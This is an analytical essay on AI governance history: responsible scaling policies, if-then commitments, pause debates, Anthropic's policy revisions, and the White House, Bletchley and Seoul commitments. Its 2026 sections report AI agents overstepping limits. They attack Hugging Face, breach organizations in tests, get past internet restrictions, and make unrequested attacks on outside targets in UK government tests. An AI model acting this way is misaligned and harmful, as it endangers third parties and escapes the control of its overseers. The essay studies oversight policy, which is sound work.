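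A pause was part of the design, even if it wasn't the purpose. METR asked whether each developer was prepared to stop improving its models, and argued that accurate tests should lead to a halt when they found dangerous capabilities. A company had to get its safeguards working if it wanted to continue. Karnofsky thinks that embarrassment and annoyed managers create most of the same pressure, and says he saw this at Anthropic. But many employees at the time also believed that missing a target could stop the company's training, so his evidence can't show how well embarrassment works alone.

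Critics cited Karnofsky's earlier writing against him. In a report on if-then commitments, he had written that companies would, if needed, delay deployment or development until the promised safeguard was ready. One critic thought it strange to read this as not applying when competitors weren't delaying. Later in the same report, however, Karnofsky suggested that a company might stop honoring its commitments if someone who hadn't made them was close to building a more capable model. In an October 2023 essay, he hoped that the policies would create a wide consensus for pausing under certain conditions, making good regulation easier to pass. In both texts, he treated pausing as something governments would eventually have to enforce.

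The critics have a better case against Anthropic. One critic recalled more than a dozen occasions on which employees said the policy bound the company as Odysseus was bound to the mast before he heard the Sirens. The critic said Karnofsky himself had always been clear and consistent in conversation. Another critic said people had made career decisions because of the promise. Karnofsky suspected there was some truth in such claims but had seen few specifics about who had promised what.

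Karnofsky acknowledged that Anthropic was responsible for the impression, and wished the original policy had not given it. He pointed out that the company had always been free to revise the document. One critic concluded that Anthropic had never committed to anything, because a company that can change its conditions at any time will pause only if its leaders still want to when the time comes. That goes a little too far, since a public promise is harder to abandon, partly because doing so angers people, as version 3.0 did. But Anthropic could still avoid a pause by revising the policy, without using the escape clause.

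### The assessment from the Centre for the Governance of AI

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who work at the think tank that produced the 2023 survey of experts, disliked version 3.0 at first but later viewed it more favorably. They expected that Anthropic would now be more likely to release a model with unacceptable risk. A pause would also have sent a signal that people took seriously, while a report that admits a high risk but defends the release would attract much less attention. They worried less than some critics because the old promise was conditional and they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause.

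They described the change as a reversal. Anthropic used to plan strong future safeguards, which it could weaken if its competitors had weaker ones. It now plans weaker safeguards, which it will strengthen if its competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. The safeguards already in place have not changed.

Williams and Freund thought Anthropic had three choices. It could keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the exception, or drop it and explain why. They preferred the third, partly because using the exception would tempt the company to argue that it was adding little to a danger others had already created. That temptation remains under version 3, because Anthropic can still justify a decision partly by comparing its models with its competitors', although its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must then approve the report.

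They also thought that a company that says it can't wait because of its rivals should push harder for laws that would bind them all. They feared that other developers would copy the weaker promises and leave out the Risk Reports. Their final judgment depended on what Anthropic and its competitors did next.

### What happened after version 3.0

Anthropic revised the policy four times between April and July 2026. Version 3.1 clarified that the company could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Version 3.2 gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews. Version 3.3 narrowed the definition of a model that could help create new biological or chemical weapons. Version 3.4 reduced the minimum audience for unredacted Risk Reports from all staff with regular clearance to 200 employees.

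Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research twice. The threshold can be met if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at twice the earlier rate, with automation plausibly the main cause and further acceleration likely. Anthropic admitted that the threshold had been hard to define.

By Anthropic's own account, the Roadmap has produced at least one success. In February 2026 the company set a goal of finding ways around its weapons filters as effectively as all the participants in its bug bounty program, which rewards people for finding them. The deadline was January 2027, and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met the goal in October with an automated system. This fits Karnofsky's belief that companies do better with goals they can reach, though Anthropic both set the goal and judged whether it had been met.

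On November 10, shortly before it sold shares to the public, Anthropic told the American securities regulator that it had met the threshold for automated research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model did not meet the threshold. The old policy's highest research threshold was similar, and Karnofsky had written that crossing it would have required a pause or slowdown. The new policy required neither unless Anthropic was clearly ahead or its competitors were all demonstrably safe. This may have made it easier for the company to announce that it had met the threshold, as Karnofsky had predicted.

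On November 30, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new frontier models, postponed the start of training for its next model by six weeks, and would wait 14 days before using newly trained models for AI research. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Scripps News) reports that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delays costly but said that no particular danger had prompted the postponement. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose on the news.

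This counts against the fear that Anthropic would never slow down once it had dropped the promise. But six weeks is far less than the years Karnofsky thought the old safeguards might take, and Anthropic can reverse a voluntary slowdown. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which announced the delay, still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei wanted Congress to set speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves, which would apply to Anthropic's competitors too.

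## If-then commitments and the argument over pausing now

In 2023, people who disagreed about how dangerous AI was could hardly agree on whether to pause its development. Karnofsky hoped they could still agree on what a developer should have to do if a model turned out to have a particular dangerous ability. An if-then commitment is a promise, made in advance, about what the developer will do in that case, and scaling policies consist largely of such promises. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, credits METR, Christiano, Karnofsky and the British government, among others, with pioneering the idea. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, if-then commitments were a key part of AI companies' safety frameworks by February 2026.

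### Karnofsky's argument

Karnofsky made the case in *We're Not Ready*, an essay of October 2023, and at more length in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). His argument has four premises:

1. People disagree deeply about whether catastrophic AI is near, and nobody can settle the question soon.
2. Many of them could still agree that a particular ability, if it appeared, would require particular safeguards.
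3. Tests can show that a model is approaching the ability early enough for its developer to respond.
4. Developers will keep to the agreement, at first voluntarily and later because the law requires it.

If all four are true, people can prepare for a pause without first agreeing that they need one. Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that safeguards against a certain ability would cost $1 billion, and that companies need them only if a model acquires that ability. Someone who sees a 60% chance of this within five years expects the commitment to cost $600 million, while someone who sees a 2% chance expects $20 million. An immediate pause costs the same whoever is right, so the second person has good reason to refuse the pause and accept the commitment.

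Karnofsky's main example, like METR's, concerned advice on weapons. The "if", which he called a tripwire, is a model that could give a malicious person a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. He pictured someone with a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. The "then" requires much the same protections against misuse and theft as METR's example, but in his version a developer that can't provide them shouldn't even keep the model.

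The most direct test would be to give such people the model, ask them to make the weapon, and compare them with a group without it. Nobody can run that experiment, so Karnofsky described easier but less informative substitutes. Participants could do similar laboratory work with a harmless pathogen, or a human expert could play the part of the AI over Slack to show where advice helps most. Most evaluators in 2024 relied on even simpler tests, such as questions about biology and chemistry. A model that answers these badly probably can't replace an expert adviser, but one that answers them well may still be far from the tripwire.

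He acknowledged that no test would ever fully rule out a dangerous ability, and that the approach suits sudden disasters better than harms that build up through many small incidents. He still wanted companies to start with rough versions. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argued that releasing early and iterating, as AI companies do with their products, might be the best hope of reducing risk fast enough.

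### The six-month pause and Karnofsky's own preference

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated March 22, made the simpler demand that all AI laboratories stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 31,000 people eventually signed it. The letter called for a public and verifiable pause that included every key developer, and for governments to impose a moratorium if companies couldn't arrange one quickly. Companies and independent experts would have used the time to write shared protocols for making systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", but no such pause followed.

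The letter was partly a response to OpenAI, which had written a month earlier that it might be important "at some point" to get independent review before training future systems, and for the most advanced projects to agree to limit the growth of computing power. The letter replied, "That point is now." OpenAI hadn't said what would trigger these measures, so each side could decide for itself whether the time had come. An if-then commitment is supposed to prevent this kind of argument.

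Karnofsky wrote in October that if it were all up to him, the world would pause too. He wanted a global pause, backed by law, that covered chips and algorithms as well as large training runs. It would lift when people knew how to go a little further with negligible risk of catastrophe, then resume, and this process might last decades. He thought a modest increase in scale could already produce a dangerous model, and that later improvements might make a harmless model dangerous if thieves had released its weights.

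He was less sure about the partial pause that campaigning might produce. He thought an American law that stopped training runs larger than existing ones would probably be good, even if enforcement was weak at first, because other countries would see it as a sign that the threat was serious. He thought an executive order would probably be bad if the next president was likely to overturn it and it did nothing to slow improvements in chips or algorithms, since AI progress could surge once the order ended. He had little confidence in either judgment and preferred to build a coalition around conditions for pausing.

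His own forecast raises a problem for if-then commitments. He saw a more than 10% chance of transformative AI within a few years, and thought that in that case nobody could realistically have sufficient protections ready in time. There was therefore a serious chance that AI would reach the capabilities named in a commitment before the required protections were ready. Companies would then have to pause for an unknown length of time or abandon the commitment.

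### The debate of October 2023

Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the company's policy, argued in *RSPs are pauses done right* that people who want a pause presumably know what should end it, and should campaign to put that condition into scaling policies. In his view, anyone without such a condition wants a permanent stop, which is unrealistic because companies and governments would have to give up value they already have. He expected them to give up possible future value more readily, and so to accept strict rules for models that didn't exist yet.

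Hubinger described one way this could succeed. Companies promise to stop when their models reach certain abilities, and governments turn the promises into law. Companies openly acknowledge in their policies that they have not yet specified a test that would show that a model capable of taking over is safe, because nobody knows how to write one. Either researchers learn to understand models' inner workings well enough to write the test, or companies have to stop until they do.

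A commenter thought the plan would fail because it left the standard undefined. If companies waited to define it, they would probably choose whatever they could achieve, and governments would let them continue because they were doing everything practical. The commenter wanted deliberately over-cautious defaults, which a company could relax only after outsiders had reviewed its argument. Anthropic's later decisions fit this prediction fairly well. It dropped its promise to define each safety level in advance, and then replaced requirements it couldn't meet with achievable goals.

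Christiano's *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* was more guarded than Hubinger's post. He considered the policies useful but no substitute for regulation, and said he would have had significant reservations if he had expected them to make regulation harder. He estimated very good policies could reduce the risk perhaps tenfold. Even then, he thought people could reasonably complain that a private company imposing a 1% risk of extinction wasn't "responsible".

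One commenter called the tenfold figure wild, because a few years' delay wouldn't help much if alignment is very hard. The commenter guessed that even a strong international treaty would only lower the chance of catastrophe from about 60% to 50%. Christiano replied that he was assuming international regulation, and that a conditional pause would last longer if alignment proved harder. His estimate reflected the chance that people would get strong evidence of danger before a catastrophe. He thought most of the risk came from failing to act on such evidence, which is a reason to doubt that voluntary policies alone could come close to a tenfold reduction.

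Other critics feared that scaling policies would reduce support for stronger measures. One argued that a moratorium's chances depend partly on what influential people say about it, so Anthropic and ARC Evals made one less likely by treating it as unrealistic. Karnofsky answered that governments with strong public support for regulation would treat company policies as a minimum, and that without such support, an industry standard that included conditional pauses would be a major improvement. Simeon Campos, commenting as simeon c, replied that the policies were a compromise only with people more optimistic than Karnofsky. He wanted ARC Evals to put Karnofsky's preference for a pause at the top of its own account of the policies, where policymakers would see it.

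In *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, Campos, who had worked on technical standards for AI, compared the policies with practice in other dangerous industries. American nuclear regulators, for example, require reactors to be designed so that core damage is expected no more than once in 10,000 years. Anthropic called it "unlikely" in its policy that an ASL-3 model could survive by itself in the outside world, but didn't say whether this meant one chance in ten or one in a thousand. Campos wanted companies to state how much risk they accepted, search systematically for hazards, and let an independent panel estimate risks such as the yearly chance that a foreign government would steal a model. He also attacked the escape clause, arguing that every company thinks it is one of the good ones.

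Such estimates would have been rough, but Campos pointed out that nuclear experts also began estimating risks with little data. Even rough figures would have shown readers what risks they were being asked to accept.

A critic replied that the real question was whether adopting imperfect policies now would make better regulation easier later. Campos had asked for an example of an industry where a weak first version became ambitious within five years. Anthropic's experience so far doesn't provide one. The company strengthened its safeguards against weapons misuse, but less than two and a half years after its first policy, it weakened its promise about what it would do if safeguards fell short.

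### The grey zone

Anthropic's ASL-3 decision in May 2025 was the first important test of whether evidence would appear in time and persuade people. Christiano had estimated a well over 90% chance that Anthropic's ASL-3 threshold would trigger before an irreversible catastrophe, and it did. Anthropic acted once it could no longer show that the risk was low, so nobody had to prove first that the model was dangerous.

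Karnofsky had hoped that the same evidence would also persuade the rest of the world, but the evidence was still inconclusive nine months later. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he called it a mistake to have imagined a single "risk line" that a company would cross before it imposed significant risk on anyone, but late enough for a campaign for global action to have a realistic chance. If a company paused alone when evidence of safety was weak but evidence of danger was not yet strong, he expected most people to see it as crying wolf.

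Unclear evidence is less of a problem for easy responses than for drastic ones. A company can add filters on its own without waiting for clearer evidence. A pause is much more useful if competitors join it or governments impose it, and they will want stronger evidence first. An if-then commitment can therefore produce the easier safeguards but not a pause, even when both depend on the same test.

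A more exact threshold may not help. Interviewees in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) disagreed about whether red lines, thresholds that trigger a large response, are effective. One, a former researcher at a leading company, called them "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Another said that the more concrete a red line is, the more "decoupled" it becomes from the danger it stands for. A model can exceed a specified score without being dangerous, or become dangerous in a way the score doesn't measure.

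When thresholds are vague, people can keep deciding that models haven't reached them. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagined commitments someone might have written in 2020, including a promise to pause if AI showed what looked like deceptive behavior or pretended to be aligned. It concluded that models had already met or nearly met all the conditions, so companies should pause now. Nobody had agreed to these conditions, and it is easy to choose ones in hindsight that models have met. But companies have also revised real conditions as models approached them, as Anthropic did when it stopped treating autonomous replication as an automatic trigger.

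### Thresholds and pauses in 2026

OpenAI's cybersecurity ratings were another test of if-then commitments. In February 2026, the company treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" risk as a precaution. In August, it said it couldn't rule out that GPT-6 Astra would reach "Critical", its top level, and paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls (Reuters, *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*). *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, September 2026) named Astra the first model at that level, and the company began releasing it two days later. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI planned to give only a small group of testers access to Astra's full abilities.

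A restricted release can be consistent with an if-then commitment. The version of OpenAI's framework that the Carnegie Endowment paper describes rated a model's risk after the company had added safeguards. OpenAI could continue developing a model rated "High" or below, and deploy one rated "Medium" or below. It is hard to judge whether the restrictions reduce the risk enough, and OpenAI made that decision about its own product.

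The UK AI Security Institute tested an early version of Astra with the cyber filters switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026), the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The filters might have stopped some of these attacks, but training a model to refuse dangerous requests doesn't prevent attacks that nobody requested.

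Most of the year's pauses had little to do with capability ratings. The table draws on the delays described earlier, *Path to Astra*, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), and reports by Anadolu Agency (July) and Press Trust of India (September).

| 2026 | What the company held back | What preceded it |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI: some training for two weeks, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run until August 28 | Its agents attacked Hugging Face |
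| August | Anthropic: external cyber evaluations, and riskier training environments for several weeks | Its models breached three organizations during misconfigured tests |
| September | OpenAI: training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | An agent in training got past internet restrictions and questioned an outside chatbot |
| September | OpenAI: the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model didn't reliably stay within its authorized scope |
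| November | Anthropic: new releases, and its next training run for six weeks | It had met its threshold for automated research, but Amodei said no particular danger prompted the training delay |

The Associated Press instead linked OpenAI's September pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed American government websites. In both accounts, the company was responding to something its systems had done.

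People argue less about whether the danger is real when the trigger is an incident rather than a test score. But incidents come after some of the harm, so relying on them makes sense only if the early ones are small enough to survive. Companies could write incidents into their commitments, for example by promising to stop a type of training whenever an agent escapes its sandbox. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. This sets a condition for ending a pause, as Hubinger wanted, but outsiders can't check a company's confidence.

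The hope that laws would replace voluntary promises has fared worse. In 2024, Karnofsky thought governments might be able to base regulations on if-then commitments in as little as two years or so. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* applied the idea to a treaty and argued for preparing rules in advance, because one technical breakthrough might put AGI only months away. By February 2026, Karnofsky saw laws and promising bills that would require companies to have something like a scaling policy, but none that came close to requiring a pause or especially ambitious safeguards.

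He also wrote then that he didn't believe such a policy would make any leading company slow down significantly on its own. The pauses later that year don't clearly prove him wrong, since most followed incidents.

### The burden of proof

If evidence can stay unclear for months, it matters a great deal what developers may do in the meantime. In *Taking control*, Miotti (2023), of the campaign group Control AI, objected that scaling policies treat AI as safe until auditors show that it is dangerous, whereas companies in high-risk industries normally have to provide evidence of safety first. Miotti also claimed that the policies didn't require companies to say whether they would pause, which was unfair to Anthropic's policy because it did promise a pause. Miotti wanted a worldwide ban on training any model with more than 10^24 calculations, with an exemption for a single international laboratory.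 That limit was a hundredth of the threshold that Anderljung and colleagues had suggested for licensing.

Some supporters of if-then commitments shared the concern about proof. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) recommended the commitments, but it also called for developers to make a safety case, because tests can reveal a dangerous ability but can't reliably rule one out. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system will stay within acceptable limits. The paper suggested that people with different forecasts could accept this requirement, since it is easier to show that a weak system is safe.

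*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) combines the two approaches. It recommends setting red lines well below where they would need to be if tests were reliable. It also recommends that when a model reaches a red line, the developer halt development until it has a principled argument for safety. Anthropic's ASL-3 decision followed a mild form of this rule, in which doubt about safety was enough to require safeguards but not a halt.

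In September 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. More than 134,000 people have signed, over four times as many as signed the 2023 letter. Signatures are a poor measure of political power, but these give no sign that scaling policies had eliminated support for a halt.

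The statement also sets conditions for ending the ban, as Hubinger had asked pause campaigners to do. People can still disagree about what counts as the consensus it requires. But the ban on building superintelligence would stay in force while they argued, whereas a scaling policy usually lets a developer continue with the safeguards it has.

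## The White House commitments and the Bletchley safety processes

Governments took up parts of the moderates' program in the second half of 2023. On July 21, at the White House, seven AI companies made promises about testing. On October 27, five days before the Bletchley summit, the British government described how a company could set danger thresholds in advance and prepare to pause. Both texts resemble the earlier writing in places, but that doesn't show influence, because two groups can borrow from the same source or think of the same obvious measure.

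### The White House commitments

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight commitments made by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The seven companies intended to keep them until regulations covered substantially the same issues.

| Commitment | Closest earlier proposal or practice |
|---|---|
| 1. Test models, with help from outside experts | ARC Evals' tests; the May 2023 paper by Shevlane and colleagues; ordinary security testing |
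| 2. Share information about dangers with governments and other companies | Reporting of accidents and near misses, which experts supported in the survey by Schuett and colleagues |
| 3. Protect unreleased model weights from theft | Karnofsky's advice on security; normal protection of trade secrets |
| 4. Reward outsiders who report flaws | Bug bounties, already common in computer security |
| 5. Help people recognize AI-generated sound and images | None in the moderates' program |
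| 6. Publish each major model's abilities, limits and test results | Reports that some companies already published with new models |
| 7. Study societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy | The concerns of critics who thought talk of extinction was a distraction |
| 8. Build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change | None in the moderates' program |

The first commitment covers every major public release. Companies promised to give "significant attention" to weapons, cyberattacks, the use of tools and physical systems, societal risks, and models' capacity to "self-replicate".

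ARC Evals, now called METR, had been testing models for that capacity. In September it noted that companies had promised at the White House to run such tests, but it didn't claim credit for the clause. The idea could have reached the White House in several ways. OpenAI had described the tests in its March report on GPT-4, and Shevlane and colleagues had listed "self-proliferation" as a dangerous capability in May. Two of the seven companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, had also given ARC Evals access to their models.

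The commitments don't include the "then" part of an if-then commitment. A company could discover that its model can copy itself, publish this finding and release the model anyway without breaking any of the eight promises. The White House wrote in its introduction that companies have a duty to make sure their products are safe before release, but it didn't define "safe" or say who would decide.

The promises that mention particular models also apply only to models more powerful overall than any released by July 2023. The testing promise is about public releases, so it doesn't cover models that a company uses only internally. Shevlane and colleagues had warned that such models could be dangerous.

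### The British paper on safety processes

In September 2023, the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked leading companies to publish their safety policies in nine areas before the summit. The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) welcomed voluntary measures that other countries could adopt quickly while people learned more about the technology.

The UK government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), its own guide to the nine areas, on the same day as the companies' policies. The government wrote that many leading companies had already committed to six of the nine in July. It added two more, on misuse and training data, and put "responsible capability scaling" first on the list. That process mostly follows METR's account of scaling policies, published a month earlier.

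| METR's component | British version |
|---|---|
| Limits | Thresholds specific enough that observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed them |
| Protections | Safeguards chosen in advance for each threshold, then a check of the remaining risk |
| Evaluation | Tests before, during and after training, with lower "buffer" thresholds to give early warning |
| Response | Preparations to pause training or reduce access if the safeguards aren't ready |
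| Accountability | Board approval, named people responsible for key decisions, and outside verification |

The government also asked for measures that METR had not listed among its main components. A company would tell the authorities when a model crossed a threshold and again before releasing it. The company might accept a risk only after making it "as low as reasonably practicable", a standard from British workplace safety law.

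In other ways the British version is milder. METR's main examples were biological weapons and self-replicating AI, while the government's example of a threshold was a significant increase in cyberattacks or fraud. METR asked whether a developer was prepared to pause, and the government asked for practical preparations, such as warning customers that they might lose access. It also said it was not "suggesting or mandating" any particular combination of measures. The paper makes no exception for a company whose rivals are reckless, but a company hardly needs one because the advice is voluntary.

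The section on testing shows clearer signs of ARC Evals' influence. It uses the team's term "autonomous replication and adaptation". It also recommends letting outside evaluators fine-tune a model, which ARC Evals hadn't been able to do with GPT-4, and examine a version without safety measures.

The British government classed self-replication as a problem of control, meaning a model's tendency to act in ways that neither users nor developers want, whereas ARC Evals had tested for the ability to replicate. A company that followed the British classification literally might be reassured by a model that showed no tendency to copy itself, even if it were able to.

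### What the companies sent back

The same seven companies published policies. The UK government's press release *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* described responsible capability scaling as something "several are already putting into action". That was generous, since researchers at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge found that only Anthropic had published a scaling policy. They scored the companies' responses, giving Anthropic 82% and Google DeepMind 75%.

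OpenAI was still writing its version, which it called a Risk-Informed Development Policy because better algorithms can make a model much more capable without much increase in scale. In *Secretary of State Michelle Donelan opens the AI Safety Summit*, Donelan asked developers to discuss "responsible, risk-informed capability scaling". Her phrase seems to combine the two companies' names for their policies, so the government probably borrowed from companies as well as from ARC Evals.

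The day before the summit, Nate Soares reviewed the requests and six of the responses in MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023). He thought most of the requests were fine but none of the policies came close to adequate. He ranked Anthropic's first, just ahead of OpenAI's, and Meta's last, which roughly matched the Cambridge ranking. But the Cambridge researchers had assessed only whether companies met the government's requests, while Soares judged whether the policies were adequate. He said he would give every company an F, though some did much better than others.

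Soares denied that anyone could scale frontier AI responsibly at that time. He still thought it was good for companies to write down when they would pause, but he wanted pausing to be the default, with companies going further only if they met stated conditions. He considered tests harmless at worst and valued them mainly because they might make the need for a shutdown obvious sooner.

He also objected to the government's request that companies "identify and address" emerging risks. He thought the wording implied that companies could watch their models, fix each problem and continue. He wanted it to allow for the possibility of discovering that the whole method of building AI was unsafe and had to be abandoned.

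His main complaint was about what governments had not done. He wanted them to:

- limit the computing power and capabilities of new systems;
- bring AI chips together in places where they could monitor them;
- halt the development of better chips indefinitely;
- set up independent risk assessments;
- plan for the moment when tests show that companies can't safely continue.

For the assessments, he proposed that a panel of actuaries estimate how much danger each company created. In principle, the company would then pay a premium to everyone it put at risk. Simeon Campos proposed a similar panel the same month. Such estimates would have addressed a problem that Matthew Gray, who helped Soares with the review, found in the written policies. Gray thought there was little to compare unless a company said something plainly foolish. For example, one company offered up to $15,000 for reports of flaws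 and another up to $20,000, and he couldn't tell whether the difference mattered. He thought a company's record would be more informative.

The request for a plan now looks like the most important of the five. Soares asked what would happen if the tests found danger and the leading companies said they couldn't continue safely, while small research groups were not far behind. The British paper explained how companies could prepare their customers for a pause, but not what the government would do about developers who kept going. In 2026, Anthropic gave much the same problem as its reason for weakening its policy.

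### The summit

The European Union and twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, agreed to the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They recognized a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. They said developers of such models had a particularly strong responsibility to test them, and encouraged developers to be open about how they planned to measure and reduce dangerous capabilities. They didn't mention thresholds or pauses.

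A smaller group went further on testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) names ten countries, the European Union and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, but not China. In a summary of the summit, the UK government (2023) reported an agreement on "state-led testing" of the next generation of models before release. Participants put off several more ambitious policies until later summits. Government testing addressed Barnes's worry that companies would judge their own models, but the summary doesn't say that a government could block a release.

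Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the company's scaling policy to the summit on November 1. He said such policies had been "initially suggested by the Alignment Research Center" (*Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). He called Anthropic's policy a prototype for regulation and hoped governments would turn the best parts of different companies' policies into rules for testing and auditing.

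Amodei also said he had spent 10–20% of his time on the policy for three months, written several drafts from scratch, and devised the system of safety levels himself. One of his co-founders had spent half their time on it. So ARC supplied the general idea, and Anthropic did much of the work of turning it into a policy. If those three months ended when Anthropic published the policy in September, the work began around June, before the companies went to the White House.

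A week after the summit, Donelan defended the voluntary approach in Parliament. According to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023), she called responsible capability scaling "a kind of smoke alarm" for developers. Matt Rodda, speaking for the Labour opposition, asked what would compel a new company to join, or stop an existing one from withdrawing. Donelan replied that a law would take about a year and the next models would arrive within six months, though she accepted that Britain would eventually have to legislate. She gave a reason for starting with promises but didn't answer Rodda's questions.

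### People who moved between the writing and government

Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce, which later became the AI Safety Institute, was a small team within Donelan's department. When the taskforce's chair, Ian Hogarth, arrived in June 2023, the department employed one researcher with experience of frontier AI. In its first progress report, published on September 7, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) announced recruits from Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety, DeepMind and Microsoft, among others. It planned to work with ARC Evals before the summit to assess risks "just beyond the frontier".

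Paul Christiano sat on the taskforce's advisory board and was among the experts who reviewed a discussion paper on AI risks that the UK government (2023) published a week before the summit. Divya Siddarth, who joined the taskforce on secondment from another partner organization, had co-written *Model evaluation for extreme risks* and *Frontier AI Regulation*.

These connections gave the moderates a way to be heard by the taskforce, but it had other advisers too. Three of the seven members of its first advisory board worked in national security, including the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. They had their own reasons to care about cyberattacks and biological weapons.

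Others joined governments too late to influence the Bletchley texts. Hogarth (2024) announced in *AI Safety Institute* that Geoffrey Irving, who had led an alignment team at Google DeepMind, would become a research director. In April 2024, Christiano became head of AI safety at the new American institute. In May 2024, the British AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report* announced that Jade Leung, another co-author of both papers, had become the institute's chief technology officer. Karnofsky had hoped governments would hire from the community that designed the tests, and they did within about a year.

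### How strong the evidence of influence is

The evidence of influence is strongest when a participant names the source of an idea. Shared wording and shared staff are weaker evidence, and similar ideas alone make influence only plausible.

| Possible influence | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| ARC's proposal on Anthropic's scaling policy | Amodei credited ARC at the summit | Stated by a participant |
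| Scaling policies on the British paper | Similar name and structure; the government thanked ARC for contributing | Shared wording and staff |
| ARC Evals' tests on the British advice about testing | The team's own term for replication; its partnership with the taskforce | Shared wording and staff |
| ARC Evals' tests on the White House testing clause | Same capability under a different name; two companies had worked with the team | Plausible |
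| Karnofsky's essays on either government text | Similar plan, from tests to promises to laws | Plausible |

Amodei's statement fits the public record. *Responsible Scaling Policies* (elifland, 2023), a page on the AI Alignment Forum, also credits ARC Evals with the proposal and Anthropic with a version of it. This is weak confirmation, since the page's editor may have relied on the same public statements. Amodei had some reason to share the credit, because a policy looks more independent if a nonprofit suggested it, but sharing it also made Anthropic look less original.

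The government's acknowledgment covers the British paper as a whole, so it doesn't show who suggested any particular clause. The government also thanked nine other groups, including RAND, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Ada Lovelace Institute, and it showed the paper to the companies before publishing it. It cited *Frontier AI Regulation* too, but only on how training data can make a model more dangerous.

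Much of what the companies committed to could have come from ordinary security work. *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023), by the law firm WilmerHale, notes that many AI companies already practiced red-teaming, and that Biden had urged executives in May to ensure their products were safe. EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) notes that NIST, the government's standards agency, had published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks six months earlier. The companies mentioned this framework in their commitment to share information.

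The promises also suited the companies, which would have guarded unreleased models as valuable property anyway and already wanted to build AI for medicine. They described testing as essential for "building successful products". These interests help explain why the July list contains so little that would stop a release.

Worry about AI after the release of ChatGPT best explains why governments acted when they did. The Washington Times (2023) reported that Biden's administration wanted to be seen acting as fears grew. Donelan told Parliament that ChatGPT had been a "breakthrough moment" and that "we were all surprised by the progress". Governments would probably have done something about AI in 2023 even if the moderates had written nothing.

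The moderates most likely influenced the details of the commitments and safety processes. Fear of ChatGPT alone wouldn't lead officials to ask whether a model can copy itself, and a security tester wouldn't normally set the conditions for halting a company's research. Even for these details, the moderates weren't the only possible source, since other dangerous industries had long used thresholds and required safety measures in advance.

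### The Seoul commitments and later laws

In May 2024, at the next summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks for severe risks before the following summit in France. *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, a forum post, described this as basically a promise to write scaling policies. It called the promise perhaps the best commitment possible short of agreeing on a specific policy, but complained that people paid almost no attention to the contents of existing policies or to whether companies followed them.

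METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that four more companies later joined the Seoul commitments and that twelve companies had published policies by December 2025. Ten months after the French summit, six of the original sixteen signatories were missing from METR's list: IBM, Inflection, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. Rodda had asked what would happen if companies didn't cooperate, and under a voluntary system the main penalty was bad publicity.

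METR found in August 2024 that every policy it studied used capability thresholds, so companies had copied a central part of the design as well as its general purpose. They could have taken the thresholds from Anthropic's policy, which came first.

Williams and Freund, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, say that the frameworks of Anthropic and the eleven companies that followed it served as a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. A code of practice for general-purpose AI sets out the European requirements in more detail. The two researchers are well placed to know, but their institute had promoted such policies, and they do not trace how lawmakers drafted the texts. Their statement is good evidence that the frameworks informed the laws, but weaker evidence about which provisions came from them.

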